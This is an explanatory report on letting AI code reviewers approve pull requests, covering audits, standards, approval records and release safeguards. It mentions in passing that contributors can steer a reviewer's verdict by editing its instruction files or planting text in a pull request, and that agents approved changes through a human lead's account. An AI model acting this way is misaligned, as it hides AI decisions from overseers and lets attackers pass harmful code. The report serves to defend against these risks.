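The main drawback is delay. GitHub's guide recommends the opposite order, so that the author can fix obvious mistakes before a person spends time on them. A maintainer who reads first will sometimes have to read the corrected version too. If this took ten extra minutes for each of the date library's 15 source changes, it would add two and a half hours of work a month.

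A sensible compromise is to have the AI review routine changes first, and a person review changes to the parser, workflow files and other protected code first. If a project must let the AI go first on every change, it can at least hide the AI's overall verdict from the human reviewer and ask them to examine one important part of the change that the AI didn't mention.

### Auditing approvals at random

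When the AI's approval is enough to merge a change, a person can still check a random sample of those approvals afterwards. If 2% of approvals are bad, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one bad approval.

If 2% of the AI's approvals are bad, an auditor who checks a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of finding at least one bad approval. In the other 36% of cases, the project would see a perfect record. Raising the chance of finding one to 95% would take a sample of about 149. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad approval in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, the chance of finding one in a sample of 50 falls to about 55%.

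The date library's policy is to read two AI-approved changes a month, or 24 a year. At the 2% rate of bad approvals, those audits have a 38% chance of including at least one. At five minutes each, auditing 50 changes a year would take just over four hours instead of about two. That is manageable for documentation changes, but auditing 50 source code changes at 30 minutes each would take 25 hours.

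The sample should be random, because changes that later need repair may not look suspicious. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests. When merged, the changes that later needed fixing looked much like the others. The same agent supplied 69.6% of the fixes, so the repair may need an independent check as well.

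Auditors should read the code without seeing the AI's comments, and the project should decide in advance what it will do if they find a bad approval. It could stop counting AI approvals for that type of file until a larger audit is complete.

### Planting faulty changes with consent

Attacks are too rare for random audits to find reliably, so a project can learn more by planting changes with known faults and seeing which reviewers catch them.

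The maintainers must agree beforehand to any test that submits deliberately flawed patches. In 2021 the Linux kernel's developers stopped accepting contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent them such patches without permission. A secret test takes up volunteers' scarce time and can leave a real vulnerability in the code.

One maintainer can coordinate the test in a private copy of the repository that can't publish releases, mixing changes that contain old vulnerabilities with ordinary ones. The other maintainers know that some changes will be faulty, but not which. The coordinator collects the human and AI verdicts separately and reveals which changes were faulty at the end.

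Testing both reviewers on the same changes also lets the project estimate the correlation between their misses. Suppose the person and the AI each miss 8 of 40 faulty changes, and 5 of those are the same. Each has a miss rate of 20%, but the joint rate is 12.5%, compared with the 4% expected if their misses were independent. Rearranging the formula gives r = (0.125 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.53. The project could then repeat the test with the person reading first and see whether r falls.

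With only 40 changes, the estimate would be uncertain, and reading them at 30 minutes each would take 20 hours, more than the date library's maintainers spend on source changes in two months. A small project might instead plant one or two faults a month. Getting a reliable rate this way would take years, but maintainers would soon see which kinds of fault both reviewers miss.

### Giving someone responsibility and enough time

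The date library's three maintainers could take weekly turns being responsible for changes that the AI approved and no person read, with the name of that week's maintainer on record. That person would handle complaints, follow up failed audits and be able to suspend the AI's approvals without asking the others. It would be unfair to blame them for every fault in code they had no reason to read, but they should be able to explain why the policy allowed a given change.

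The project needs a limit on how much one person reviews in a day. Suppose an agent opens 12 source changes at once and each takes 30 minutes to review. A maintainer who reviews them all in one day will spend six hours on them and will be tempted to rely on the AI's verdicts by the end. A limit of two hours a day would spread the work over three days.

Limiting review sessions to two hours makes the queue longer, which may discourage contributors. The project can ask for fewer or smaller changes, but it shouldn't count an AI comment as an approval because the queue is full. The two-hour limit is only a starting point, and maintainers should lower it if they miss more planted faults near the end of a session than at the beginning.

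## Standards, project policies and laws on whose approval counts

Under the date library's policy, an AI reviewer's approval is enough to merge about 20 documentation changes a month. GitHub allows this, but a company that depends on the library may also expect it to meet a published standard. Three of the main standards, all from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), call for approval by a person: Scorecard, a tool that grades projects automatically; the *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), a list of controls; and SLSA, whose current version, 1.2, added the rules on source code.

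| Standard | Version | Deciding words | Does an AI approval satisfy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scorecard, Code-Review check | 5.5.0, in use on 7 September 2026 | "requires human code review" | No |
| Security Baseline, control OSPS-QA-07.01 | 28 August 2026 | "at least one non-author human approval" | No |
| SLSA, Source Level 4 | 1.2, released 24 November 2025 | "two or more trusted persons" | No |

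### Scorecard

Scorecard's Code-Review check looks at roughly the last 30 commits to see whether somebody reviewed each change. According to OpenSSF's documentation, reviews by bots, including AI bots, "do not count as code review", because they give no confidence that a second person will understand the change if its author becomes unavailable. A bot's analysis may still earn credit under a separate check for static analysis.

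The check also accepts what OpenSSF calls implicit review, where the person who merged a change is not the one who committed it. If Copilot approves an outside contributor's pull request and a maintainer merges it without reading it, the check may count the merge as a review, even though it gives no credit for Copilot's approval.

Another Scorecard check, Branch-Protection, gives points for settings such as requiring at least one reviewer. A project that starts counting Copilot's approvals keeps that setting, so its score on this check probably won't change, even though the setting no longer guarantees a human reviewer.

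According to the documentation, one unreviewed change by a person lowers the code review score by seven points out of ten, and a second removes the other three. A project can still score well overall. OpenSSF (2026) scored its own security tool Allstar 0 for code review on 7 September, after finding no approvals on any of five sets of changes, but gave it 7.6 overall. Downstream users who care about review should therefore look at the individual check.

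OpenSSF doesn't intend Scorecard as a requirement for every project, and warns that its checks raise false alarms and miss problems. But projects can't entirely ignore it, because OpenSSF scans a million of the most critical ones every week and publishes the results. Companies also see the scores in commercial products, such as the one described in Checkmarx's *Repository Health (OSSF Scorecard)*.

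### The Security Baseline

The Baseline has three levels. Level 1 is for any project, Level 2 for projects with at least two maintainers and a few regular users, and Level 3 for projects with many regular users. Only Level 3 requires an approval before merging. A candidate version from February 2025, OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2025), required "at least one non-author approval", which an AI reviewer could arguably have given. By August 2026, OpenSSF had added the word "human" to the requirement.

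The control applies to every commit to the main branch, including documentation changes. If the date library has many regular users, its policy therefore fails Level 3, even if the 20 documentation changes are harmless. It can still meet Level 2.

The platform must also enforce the human approval, so it isn't enough that a person usually reviews changes. A project that counts Copilot's approvals could still meet Level 3 by requiring two approvals for every change, since Copilot can supply only one, or by naming human code owners for every file. Either way, a person must approve every change, so the project saves no review time. An older project should also check whether approvals from its workflows count. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to prevent this but left such approvals counting by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

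Two Level 1 controls matter even for an AI reviewer that only comments. Automated jobs must sanitise text from strangers, such as pull request titles, before using it, and jobs that handle strangers' code must not have access to privileged credentials. Cline's issue-sorting workflow would have failed the first control.

### SLSA

Because SLSA's trusted persons must be human, an AI reviewer can't be one of the two that Source Level 4 requires. The specification allows one exception, for a "trusted robot". A project may permanently exempt such a program from a policy, for example by letting it merge a change that two people haven't reviewed.

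SLSA's wording leaves some room for a project to call its AI reviewer a trusted robot and still claim Level 4, but doing so would at best follow the letter of the standard. Its examples of trusted robots are Dependabot and programs that move code between repositories. These bring in their own changes, while an AI reviewer judges changes by strangers. SLSA also requires that no single person can influence a trusted robot's identity or code. Copilot reads its instructions from the branch under review, so a contributor can influence its verdict, if not its code.

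Levels 1 to 3 don't require code review. At Level 3, the platform must enforce whatever rules the project has chosen and produce evidence that it did, so a project that counts AI approvals can honestly claim that level.

### What large projects ask of people

Linux kernel contributors send patches by email, and a maintainer decides which to apply. The kernel has no rule like GitHub's required approvals. The kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants bars them from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a person can certify the right to submit the code. That person must review whatever the AI wrote and take full responsibility for it. An "Assisted-by" line discloses the tool and the model version.

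LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, adopted a policy in January 2026 that requires a human in the loop. Contributors must read AI-written material before requesting review, be able to answer questions about it, and label contributions that contain a substantial amount of it. They remain the authors and are responsible for the result. The policy also bars automated review tools from posting comments that no person has checked, though contributors may use tools that keep a person in control. An approval that Copilot submitted by itself would clearly violate the policy.

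The Linux kernel's policy concerns who can legally vouch for a contribution. LLVM's policy is meant to protect reviewers' time, because a contributor who submits unread AI output leaves someone else to understand it. Neither policy depends on how good the models are at finding bugs.

Other projects have been more open to AI review. A maintainer of OVN-Kubernetes, which provides networking for clusters of servers, weighed Copilot against CodeRabbit on the project's mailing list. The maintainer hadn't seen very promising results from Copilot, but suggested trying it on the project's code for a few days.

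Vercel, which relies on AI review much more heavily, counts its agent's approval for low-risk changes, but never for authors it doesn't trust.

*Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* (Cornelißen, 2026) makes a good case for letting AI approvals count in some situations. People who work alone have often switched off or bypassed the approval requirement, and an AI review is better than none. Teams spread over three continents can wait a day for somebody to approve a one-line change. When a bot opens thirty dependency updates a week, a person eventually approves them without looking.

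The last example doesn't suit Copilot because, according to Cornelißen's own article, Copilot doesn't review dependency lists. GitHub's documentation doesn't explain whether Copilot would approve a pull request that changes only these lists. Cornelißen suggests checking this in a test repository by opening a pull request that edits only `package.json`. Any project that counts Copilot's approvals should run this test, which takes a few minutes, and exclude dependency lists from those approvals whatever the result.

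Projects also need a way to tell human reviewers from AI ones. In a commit by Walther, one version of the labelling code for Nixpkgs, a large collection of software packages, filters out reviews from accounts that GitHub marks as bots. That works for Copilot, which has its own account, but it would have missed the agents at Manji's startup, which approved changes through the technical lead's account.

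### Legal duties in the EU

Scorecard, the Baseline and SLSA are voluntary unless a customer's contract requires them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, is binding law for software and connected devices that businesses supply on the EU market. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers, meaning those who market a product under their own name, even free of charge.

The Act takes effect in stages under the timetable adopted in 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, fix new ones throughout a support period, and regularly test and review the products' security. They will also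 have to exercise due diligence over components from others, including open-source ones.

Open-source stewards have lighter duties. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. It must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, and it has limited reporting duties. These duties also apply from 11 December 2027. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaching the Act.

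Three volunteers who publish a date library outside any commercial activity are neither manufacturers nor stewards, so the Act doesn't regulate how they approve changes. But a company that builds the library into a product remains responsible for that product, and may well ask the volunteers to say who reviewed the code.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve each change, and it has no rule about AI reviewers. OpenSSF's Baseline links many of its controls to parts of the Act, but not the one on human approval. This fits that reading but isn't legal proof, because OpenSSF warns that the links are only approximate. A manufacturer could presumably use AI approvals as part of its process, but it would still have to show that its product was secure, and it couldn't shift responsibility to the reviewer or the reviewer's vendor.

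### US guidance on secure development

US policy works mainly through government purchasing. Executive Order 14028 of 12 May 2021 called for security requirements for software the federal government buys. The standards agency NIST set out the practices in its Secure Software Development Framework (version 1.1, February 2022). In January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring agencies to collect a standard statement of compliance from suppliers and let each agency decide what to ask for. The framework is therefore guidance that becomes binding when a contract includes it.

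NIST's framework distinguishes code review, in which a person reads the code, from code analysis, in which tools examine it, and lets each organisation decide whether to use one or both. It doesn't classify approval by an AI reviewer, but code analysis is the better fit. A supplier could follow the framework with AI analysis alone, as long as it didn't describe this to a customer as code review.

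In *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, Smith (2025), a developer at the software company SAS Institute, explains how his company used SLSA to meet these requirements. He matches several lower SLSA levels to particular NIST practices. But he doesn't match two-person review to any of them, and calls it the company's own "gold standard for production code".

A project or company can also create a duty for itself. Cornelißen points out that teams often require approvals to keep a promise made in a certification, a customer contract or an internal policy. He advises finding the exact wording of that promise before turning on Copilot's approvals. If the promise is "a second person", counting Copilot's approval would break it. If it is only "an approval", it is less clear whether Copilot's counts, and the team should ask its auditor or customer before changing the setting.

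### An approval record that outsiders can check

To apply any of these rules, a downstream user has to know who or what approved each change. SLSA mentions a "code review" attestation, a signed statement about how a review took place, but leaves the format to the hosting platform, so for now a project has to design its own approval record.

The example below is for an invented correction to the date library's user guide. An AI reviewer approved the correction in a workflow that the project runs itself.

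| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Repository and branch | datelib/datelib, main |
| Commit approved | `7b3e91c04d5a2f68e1b09c7d3a4f5e6278190abc` |
| Commit merged | `c20d84af6b137e95d0428fa1be63c97512d8e0f4`, with identical files |
| Author | Rasmus Lind, no coding agent declared |
| Approver and type | datelib-reviewer, AI reviewer |
| Model version | Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort |
| Prompt version | `review-prompt.md` from main, commit `e41f07b92c6d583a0f9e17b4c8d25a6390fb7e12` |
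| Checks run | Links: passed. Code examples: passed. Protected files: none changed. |
| Overrides | One low-severity comment on wording, dismissed by Tom Reyes: "matches our style guide" |
| Responsible person | Mara Okafor, maintainer on duty. No human approval. |
| Time of approval | 3 December 2026, 14:12 UTC |

The record has two commits because GitHub can combine a pull request's commits into a new one with a different identifier when it merges them. A user can compare the files in both to confirm that the project merged what the reviewer approved. If the project merged another change in between, the files will differ, and the project should run its tests again on the combined version.

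The model field is hard to fill in when the reviewer is a hosted service. If GitHub doesn't disclose which models Copilot used, the accurate entry is "not disclosed".

In July, GitHub (2026) added `REVIEW.md`, `GEMINI.md` and `CLAUDE.md` to the instruction files that Copilot reads. The prompt field in a record of a Copilot review should therefore list every instruction file in the branch, with its exact version. Otherwise nobody could tell later whether the contributor had changed the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request.

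Overrides show where a person disagreed with the AI. Since August, GitHub has let people give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment, and the project can copy that reason into the record. The project should also record whenever an administrator bypasses a failed check.

The program that posts the approval should write the record, using facts from the platform wherever possible. If the AI reviewer wrote it, someone could falsify the record as well as the verdict by planting text in a pull request.

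To use the records, a company would find the commit behind a release and collect the records for every change since the previous release. It would then verify the signatures and apply its own rule, for instance that AI approval is enough only for documentation. *SLSA End-to-End With AMPEL & Friends* (2025) demonstrates a similar check in a project's release process. Before building a release, the workflow confirms that the commit has signed evidence of SLSA Source Level 3 from the expected signer. Since Level 3 doesn't require review, a project would need to add its own rule to distinguish human approvals from AI approvals.

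### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the record was true. If an agent approves a change through a maintainer's account, the platform can sign an accurate record of that account's approval, and a reader will wrongly conclude that a person made the decision. A signature also doesn't show that the code is safe. For example, Jia Tan's signatures on the XZ archives were genuine even though the archives were malicious.

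The approval record is also stronger if the platform and the project each sign the part they observed. The platform can vouch for the account, the commit and the time, but if the project runs its own AI reviewer, only the project knows which prompt and model it used. Users still have only the project's word for the model version unless the model's provider signs it too.

### Counting approvals and asking for understanding

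A platform can count approvals, but it can't check whether anybody understood the code. Cornelißen observes that the usual rule checks the number of approvals, not whether a second person looked at the code. A project that counts Copilot's approval toward that number still complies with the rule, although the rule no longer provides the same protection.

Human approvals are often perfunctory too, as Vercel found. If approving a change without reading it satisfies the Baseline, it seems odd to reject an AI reviewer that has run tests and followed the change through the whole repository. This objection is right as far as finding faults goes, and a standard that ranks the unread approval above the AI review uses the wrong measure for that purpose.

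Besides helping to catch faults, the standards' requirement for human approval makes it possible, though not certain, that someone will understand the change. A person who approved a change without reading it can still be asked to explain it, lose the right to approve, or learn the code when it breaks. However, according to OpenSSF's documentation for Scorecard, a human reviewer may miss malicious code, collude with its author, or be the author under another name.

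A project could require more than a click by having the human approver write two sentences in the pull request about what the change makes the software do differently and what could go wrong. An AI could write those sentences, so another maintainer would occasionally have to ask the approver about them in conversation. No platform can enforce this automatically, and a project with only one maintainer has nobody else to question the approver. The Linux kernel's "Reviewed-by" line works on a similar principle, since a reviewer who adds it makes a personal statement that others can challenge.

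A project that counts AI approvals can at least avoid presenting them as human ones. SLSA lets a project add its own labels to the signed summary of a version and define what they mean, as long as the labels begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`. SLSA contributors (2025) had earlier proposed a standard label, `TWO_PARTY_REVIEW`, that a project could claim separately from any SLSA level.

The wording of such a label matters because the summary covers all the changes that went into a version, not only the latest. One spelling fix that only an AI approved would make a label like `ORG_SOURCE_HUMAN_REVIEWED` false for every later version. The date library could instead use `ORG_SOURCE_HUMAN_REVIEWED_EXCEPT_GUIDE`, starting from the day it adopted its policy. A bank that uses the library could then accept AI-approved spelling fixes while still requiring that a person approve every change to the parser.

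## Controlling releases and recovering after a bad merge

A project that counts an AI reviewer's approvals should expect the reviewer to approve a harmful change eventually. A maintainer can easily revert that change before a release but can't remove it from users' machines afterwards. Merging and releasing should therefore be separate decisions, and an account or program that can merge code should not hold a credential for publishing it.

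Many projects start a release workflow after every merge. If such a project also merges approved changes automatically and requires only the AI reviewer's approval, a change can be released to users without human approval.

### Three routes to a bad release

Three common routes to a harmful release are a bad merge, a stolen publishing token and a hijacked release workflow. An attacker hijacked the release workflow of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, on 11 May 2026.

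According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, an attacker opened a pull request from a fork, and a workflow running under `pull_request_target` built the submitted code, which planted files in the project's shared cache. The attacker then emptied and closed the pull request. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged two harmless fixes by other people. Each merge started the release workflow, which loaded the planted files. Code in those files took the workflow's publishing credential from memory and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. Better code review would not have prevented this, because nobody merged any harmful code.

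GitHub restricted this use of caches a month later, but attackers have other ways into a release workflow. The table shows which routes each control can block.

| Control | Stolen token | Hijacked release workflow | Bad merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human sign-off on the release | Yes, if direct publishing is off | Yes, if the person notices | Only if the person reads the changes |
| Short-lived credentials | Yes, if old tokens are gone | No | No |
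| Build provenance | If users check it | Rarely | No |
| Reproducible builds | If somebody rebuilds the package | If somebody rebuilds the package | No |
| Comparing package and source | Yes | Yes | No |

### Human sign-off

npm has offered sign-off to all projects since 22 May 2026, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). The release workflow uploads the finished package to a queue, and a maintainer releases it by confirming with a second factor, such as a security key. The project can limit the workflow's credential so that it can only add packages to the queue. With this in place, TanStack's attacker would have needed a maintainer to approve 42 packages that nobody had planned to release.

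Sign-off fails when people confirm out of habit. npm lets a maintainer release up to 100 packages with one confirmation, so all 42 packages could have been released at once.

Sign-off is also the only one of the five controls that can stop a bad merge, provided somebody reads what has changed since the last release. For the date library, rereading a month's 20 AI-approved guide changes would take the 100 minutes that AI approval saved. A program could instead use the approval records to confirm that none of those changes touched a file in the package. If a project lets AI approve source code, a person should read those changes before the release. This uses up much of the time saved, but contributors still get their changes merged quickly.

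### Short-lived credentials and provenance

With trusted publishing, a project tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish its packages. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity and the registry accepts a credential that soon expires, so there is no permanent token to steal. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), LiteLLM has since adopted trusted publishing.

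Trusted publishing doesn't help once an attacker's code is running inside the named workflow. At TanStack, the workflow skipped its publishing step because the tests failed, but the malware could still request a credential. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers. Attackers abused release workflows again in November, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026). A safer design gives publishing permission only to a small final job that uploads a finished file without building anything or loading a cache.

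Build provenance is a signed record of which workflow built a package and from which source. Users who check it can detect a package that an attacker built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen token. But a hijacked workflow still produces a valid record, as happened at TanStack. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes another case in August, involving ten malicious versions of a different package.

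SLSA's (2026) analysis of the TanStack attack explains that npm's provenance meets only Build Level 2, which doesn't require the platform to isolate builds from one another. Level 3 requires this isolation, which would have blocked the planted cache. But no level helps with a bad merge, because the provenance record accurately names a commit that contains the harmful code.

Checking provenance can also block good releases. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses any version with weaker provenance evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found that it would have flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases, but that the attackers could have avoided detection in 15 of those 17 cases by adding evidence. The rule also blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. In 14 of those cases, the cause was a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

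### Rebuilding and comparing the package

A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. An independent party can then rebuild a release on its own machines and compare the two files, which would differ if a poisoned cache had altered the project's build. Many builds aren't reproducible, often because they write the current time or a folder name into the output, and fixing this takes work.

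A simpler check is to unpack the release and compare its files with the reviewed commit. TanStack's malicious packages contained a 2.3 MB script absent from the normal package, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats LiteLLM as another mismatch between package and source. This check would also have exposed the altered build script in the XZ archives. It works less well for files that the build generates or compresses, since those always differ from the source. It is best run while the package awaits sign-off, because npm lets maintainers download it from the queue.

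Both methods confirm only that the package matches the source. If an AI reviewer has approved harmful source code, an exact rebuild will include that code.

### Waiting before taking a new version

Downstream users can protect themselves by waiting a few days before accepting a new version, which gives others time to find any malware. GitHub's Dependabot has waited three days by default since July 2026, as Willison noted in *dependency-cooldowns* (2026). Before that, projects had to set a delay themselves. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had done so by the end of April, most often choosing seven days.

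There is good evidence that a short wait helps against one kind of attack, in which attackers use stolen credentials to publish malicious releases. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 such incidents, involving 41 releases that stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. The longest known lifetime was 2.5 days, so a three-day wait would have kept out as many releases as a seven-day wait.

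These figures probably overstate the protection against a bad merge. Maintainers can immediately recognise a release they never made, but they expect the release that contains a bad merge. The XZ backdoor was public for about five weeks. Arghire (2026) describes a campaign of eight malicious packages that began in August 2023 in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*. *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that another package had logged millions of downloads before its removal. GitHub warns in *The case for a cooldown* that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems.

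Waiting can delay security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, reduce this problem by exempting security updates from the wait. The exemption should depend on a published advisory, since an attacker can write "urgent security fix" in any release notes. Fixes that nobody has labelled as security updates will still arrive late.

Another objection, made in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, is that people who wait are relying on others to get hacked and raise the alarm. In a discussion of that essay on the forum Lobsters, one participant replied that security scanners had found the recent attacks, including the one on LiteLLM, and that no victims were needed. But according to Integrity360, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM malware after it accidentally crashed their own system.

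Waiting would still help if everybody did it, because scanners can examine a package without anyone installing it for real use, though malware that people notice only by its effects would be discovered later. The essay proposes a better arrangement, in which the registry holds each new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it. Debian already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing distribution. A queue like this protects everyone, including people who don't know about waiting periods, but it needs staff to speed up urgent fixes.

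### One bad release with and without a delay

PyPI reported that users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. It estimated that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installs were taking the newest version automatically.

Suppose people install the date library 6,000 times an hour, or about a million times a week, and half of those installs take the newest version as soon as it is published. On Monday at 09:00 the project merges a harmful change that its AI reviewer approved, and the release workflow publishes it immediately. A scanner flags the package, and the registry withdraws it at 11:30. By then people have installed the harmful version 2.5 × 3,000 = 7,500 times.

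With a one-day hold, the release is due on Tuesday at 09:00. If a maintainer reads the change on Monday afternoon and recognises the problem, nobody installs it, but if nobody reads it before then, the same 7,500 installs happen on Tuesday. The table also shows the outcome if discovery takes five days.

| Arrangement | Installs if withdrawn 2.5 hours after release | Installs if withdrawn 5 days after release |
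| --- | --- | --- |
| No delay | 7,500 | 360,000 |
| One-day hold, nobody reads the change | 7,500 | 360,000 |
| One-day hold, a maintainer finds the problem | 0 | 0 |
| Three-day wait by half of the users who take new versions at once | 3,750 | 252,000 |
| Three-day wait by all of them | 0 | 144,000 |

The calculation assumes that installs happen at a constant rate, that the other half of installs stay on an older version throughout, that withdrawal works instantly, and that discovery takes equally long however many people wait. The last assumption is doubtful, because if only a victim could have noticed the malware and everybody waited three days, the first installs would come on Thursday and the total would be 7,500 again. The number of installs may also exceed the number of victims, because one automated job may install the library many times a day.

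A hold helps only if someone reads the code during it. The date library's maintainers could give that job to whoever is on duty that week, and could let urgent security fixes skip the hold once a second maintainer has read them.

### Recovering from a bad AI-approved merge

Maintainers should write down the recovery procedure beforehand and decide who may start it alone. TanStack's response is a useful model because its *Postmortem* gives the times. An outside researcher reported the malware at about 19:50, roughly half an hour after the first malicious release. By 20:10 a maintainer had removed everyone else's permission to push code, and by 21:30 the team had found the cause, emptied the caches and published an advisory.

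1. Stop automatic merging, stop counting the AI reviewer's approvals, and pause the release workflow. Dismiss the approvals it has already given to open pull requests, so that nobody merges one by accident.

2. Revoke every credential that the harmful code could have reached, and empty the shared caches. Save the workflow logs first. Then check that the old credentials really have stopped working, because Cline deleted the wrong token and an attacker used the one it had missed.

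3. Revert the merge and withdraw the release. A project may not be able to do the second part itself. npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on, so TanStack could only mark its versions as deprecated and wait for npm's staff, which it says adds hours of delay. Deleting a repository isn't enough either. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that malicious Go modules often remained available from the Go proxy, which serves stored copies of packages, after their GitHub repositories had disappeared. The maintainers should also publish a clean version, with an advisory so that update tools don't hold it back for three days.

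4. Find every change that the same reviewer configuration approved, using the model, prompt and effort level in the approval records. If a hosted service doesn't disclose its model, include everything since the reviewer last passed the project's tests. Check the project's other packages too. TanStack scanned all 295 of its packages, and attackers had backdoored 32 packages under Red Hat's official name on npm, as Mascellino reported in *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (2026).

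5. Review those changes again, starting with released code and anything else by the same contributor. As in the random audits, a person should read them without seeing the AI's comments. If the date library had used one configuration for three months, this would mean about 60 guide changes and five hours of reading.

6. Tell downstream users which versions are affected, when they were available, what the code did and what to do now. TanStack advised anyone who had installed an affected version that day to replace the cloud, GitHub, npm and server-login credentials on that machine. The notice should also appear somewhere outside the repository. During the LiteLLM attack, according to Integrity360, the attackers flooded the public report with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it. Users may need help for weeks. Grafana Labs, which the TanStack attack hit on 11 May, had outside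 investigators begin searching its logs on 1 June.

7. Add the harmful change to the reviewer's tests, together with the correct fix and several differently worded descriptions. Maintainers can easily adjust a prompt until it catches one known case, so they should also keep back a few similar changes that they didn't use while adjusting it. The reviewer's approvals should count again only after it rejects the harmful versions and accepts the fixes.
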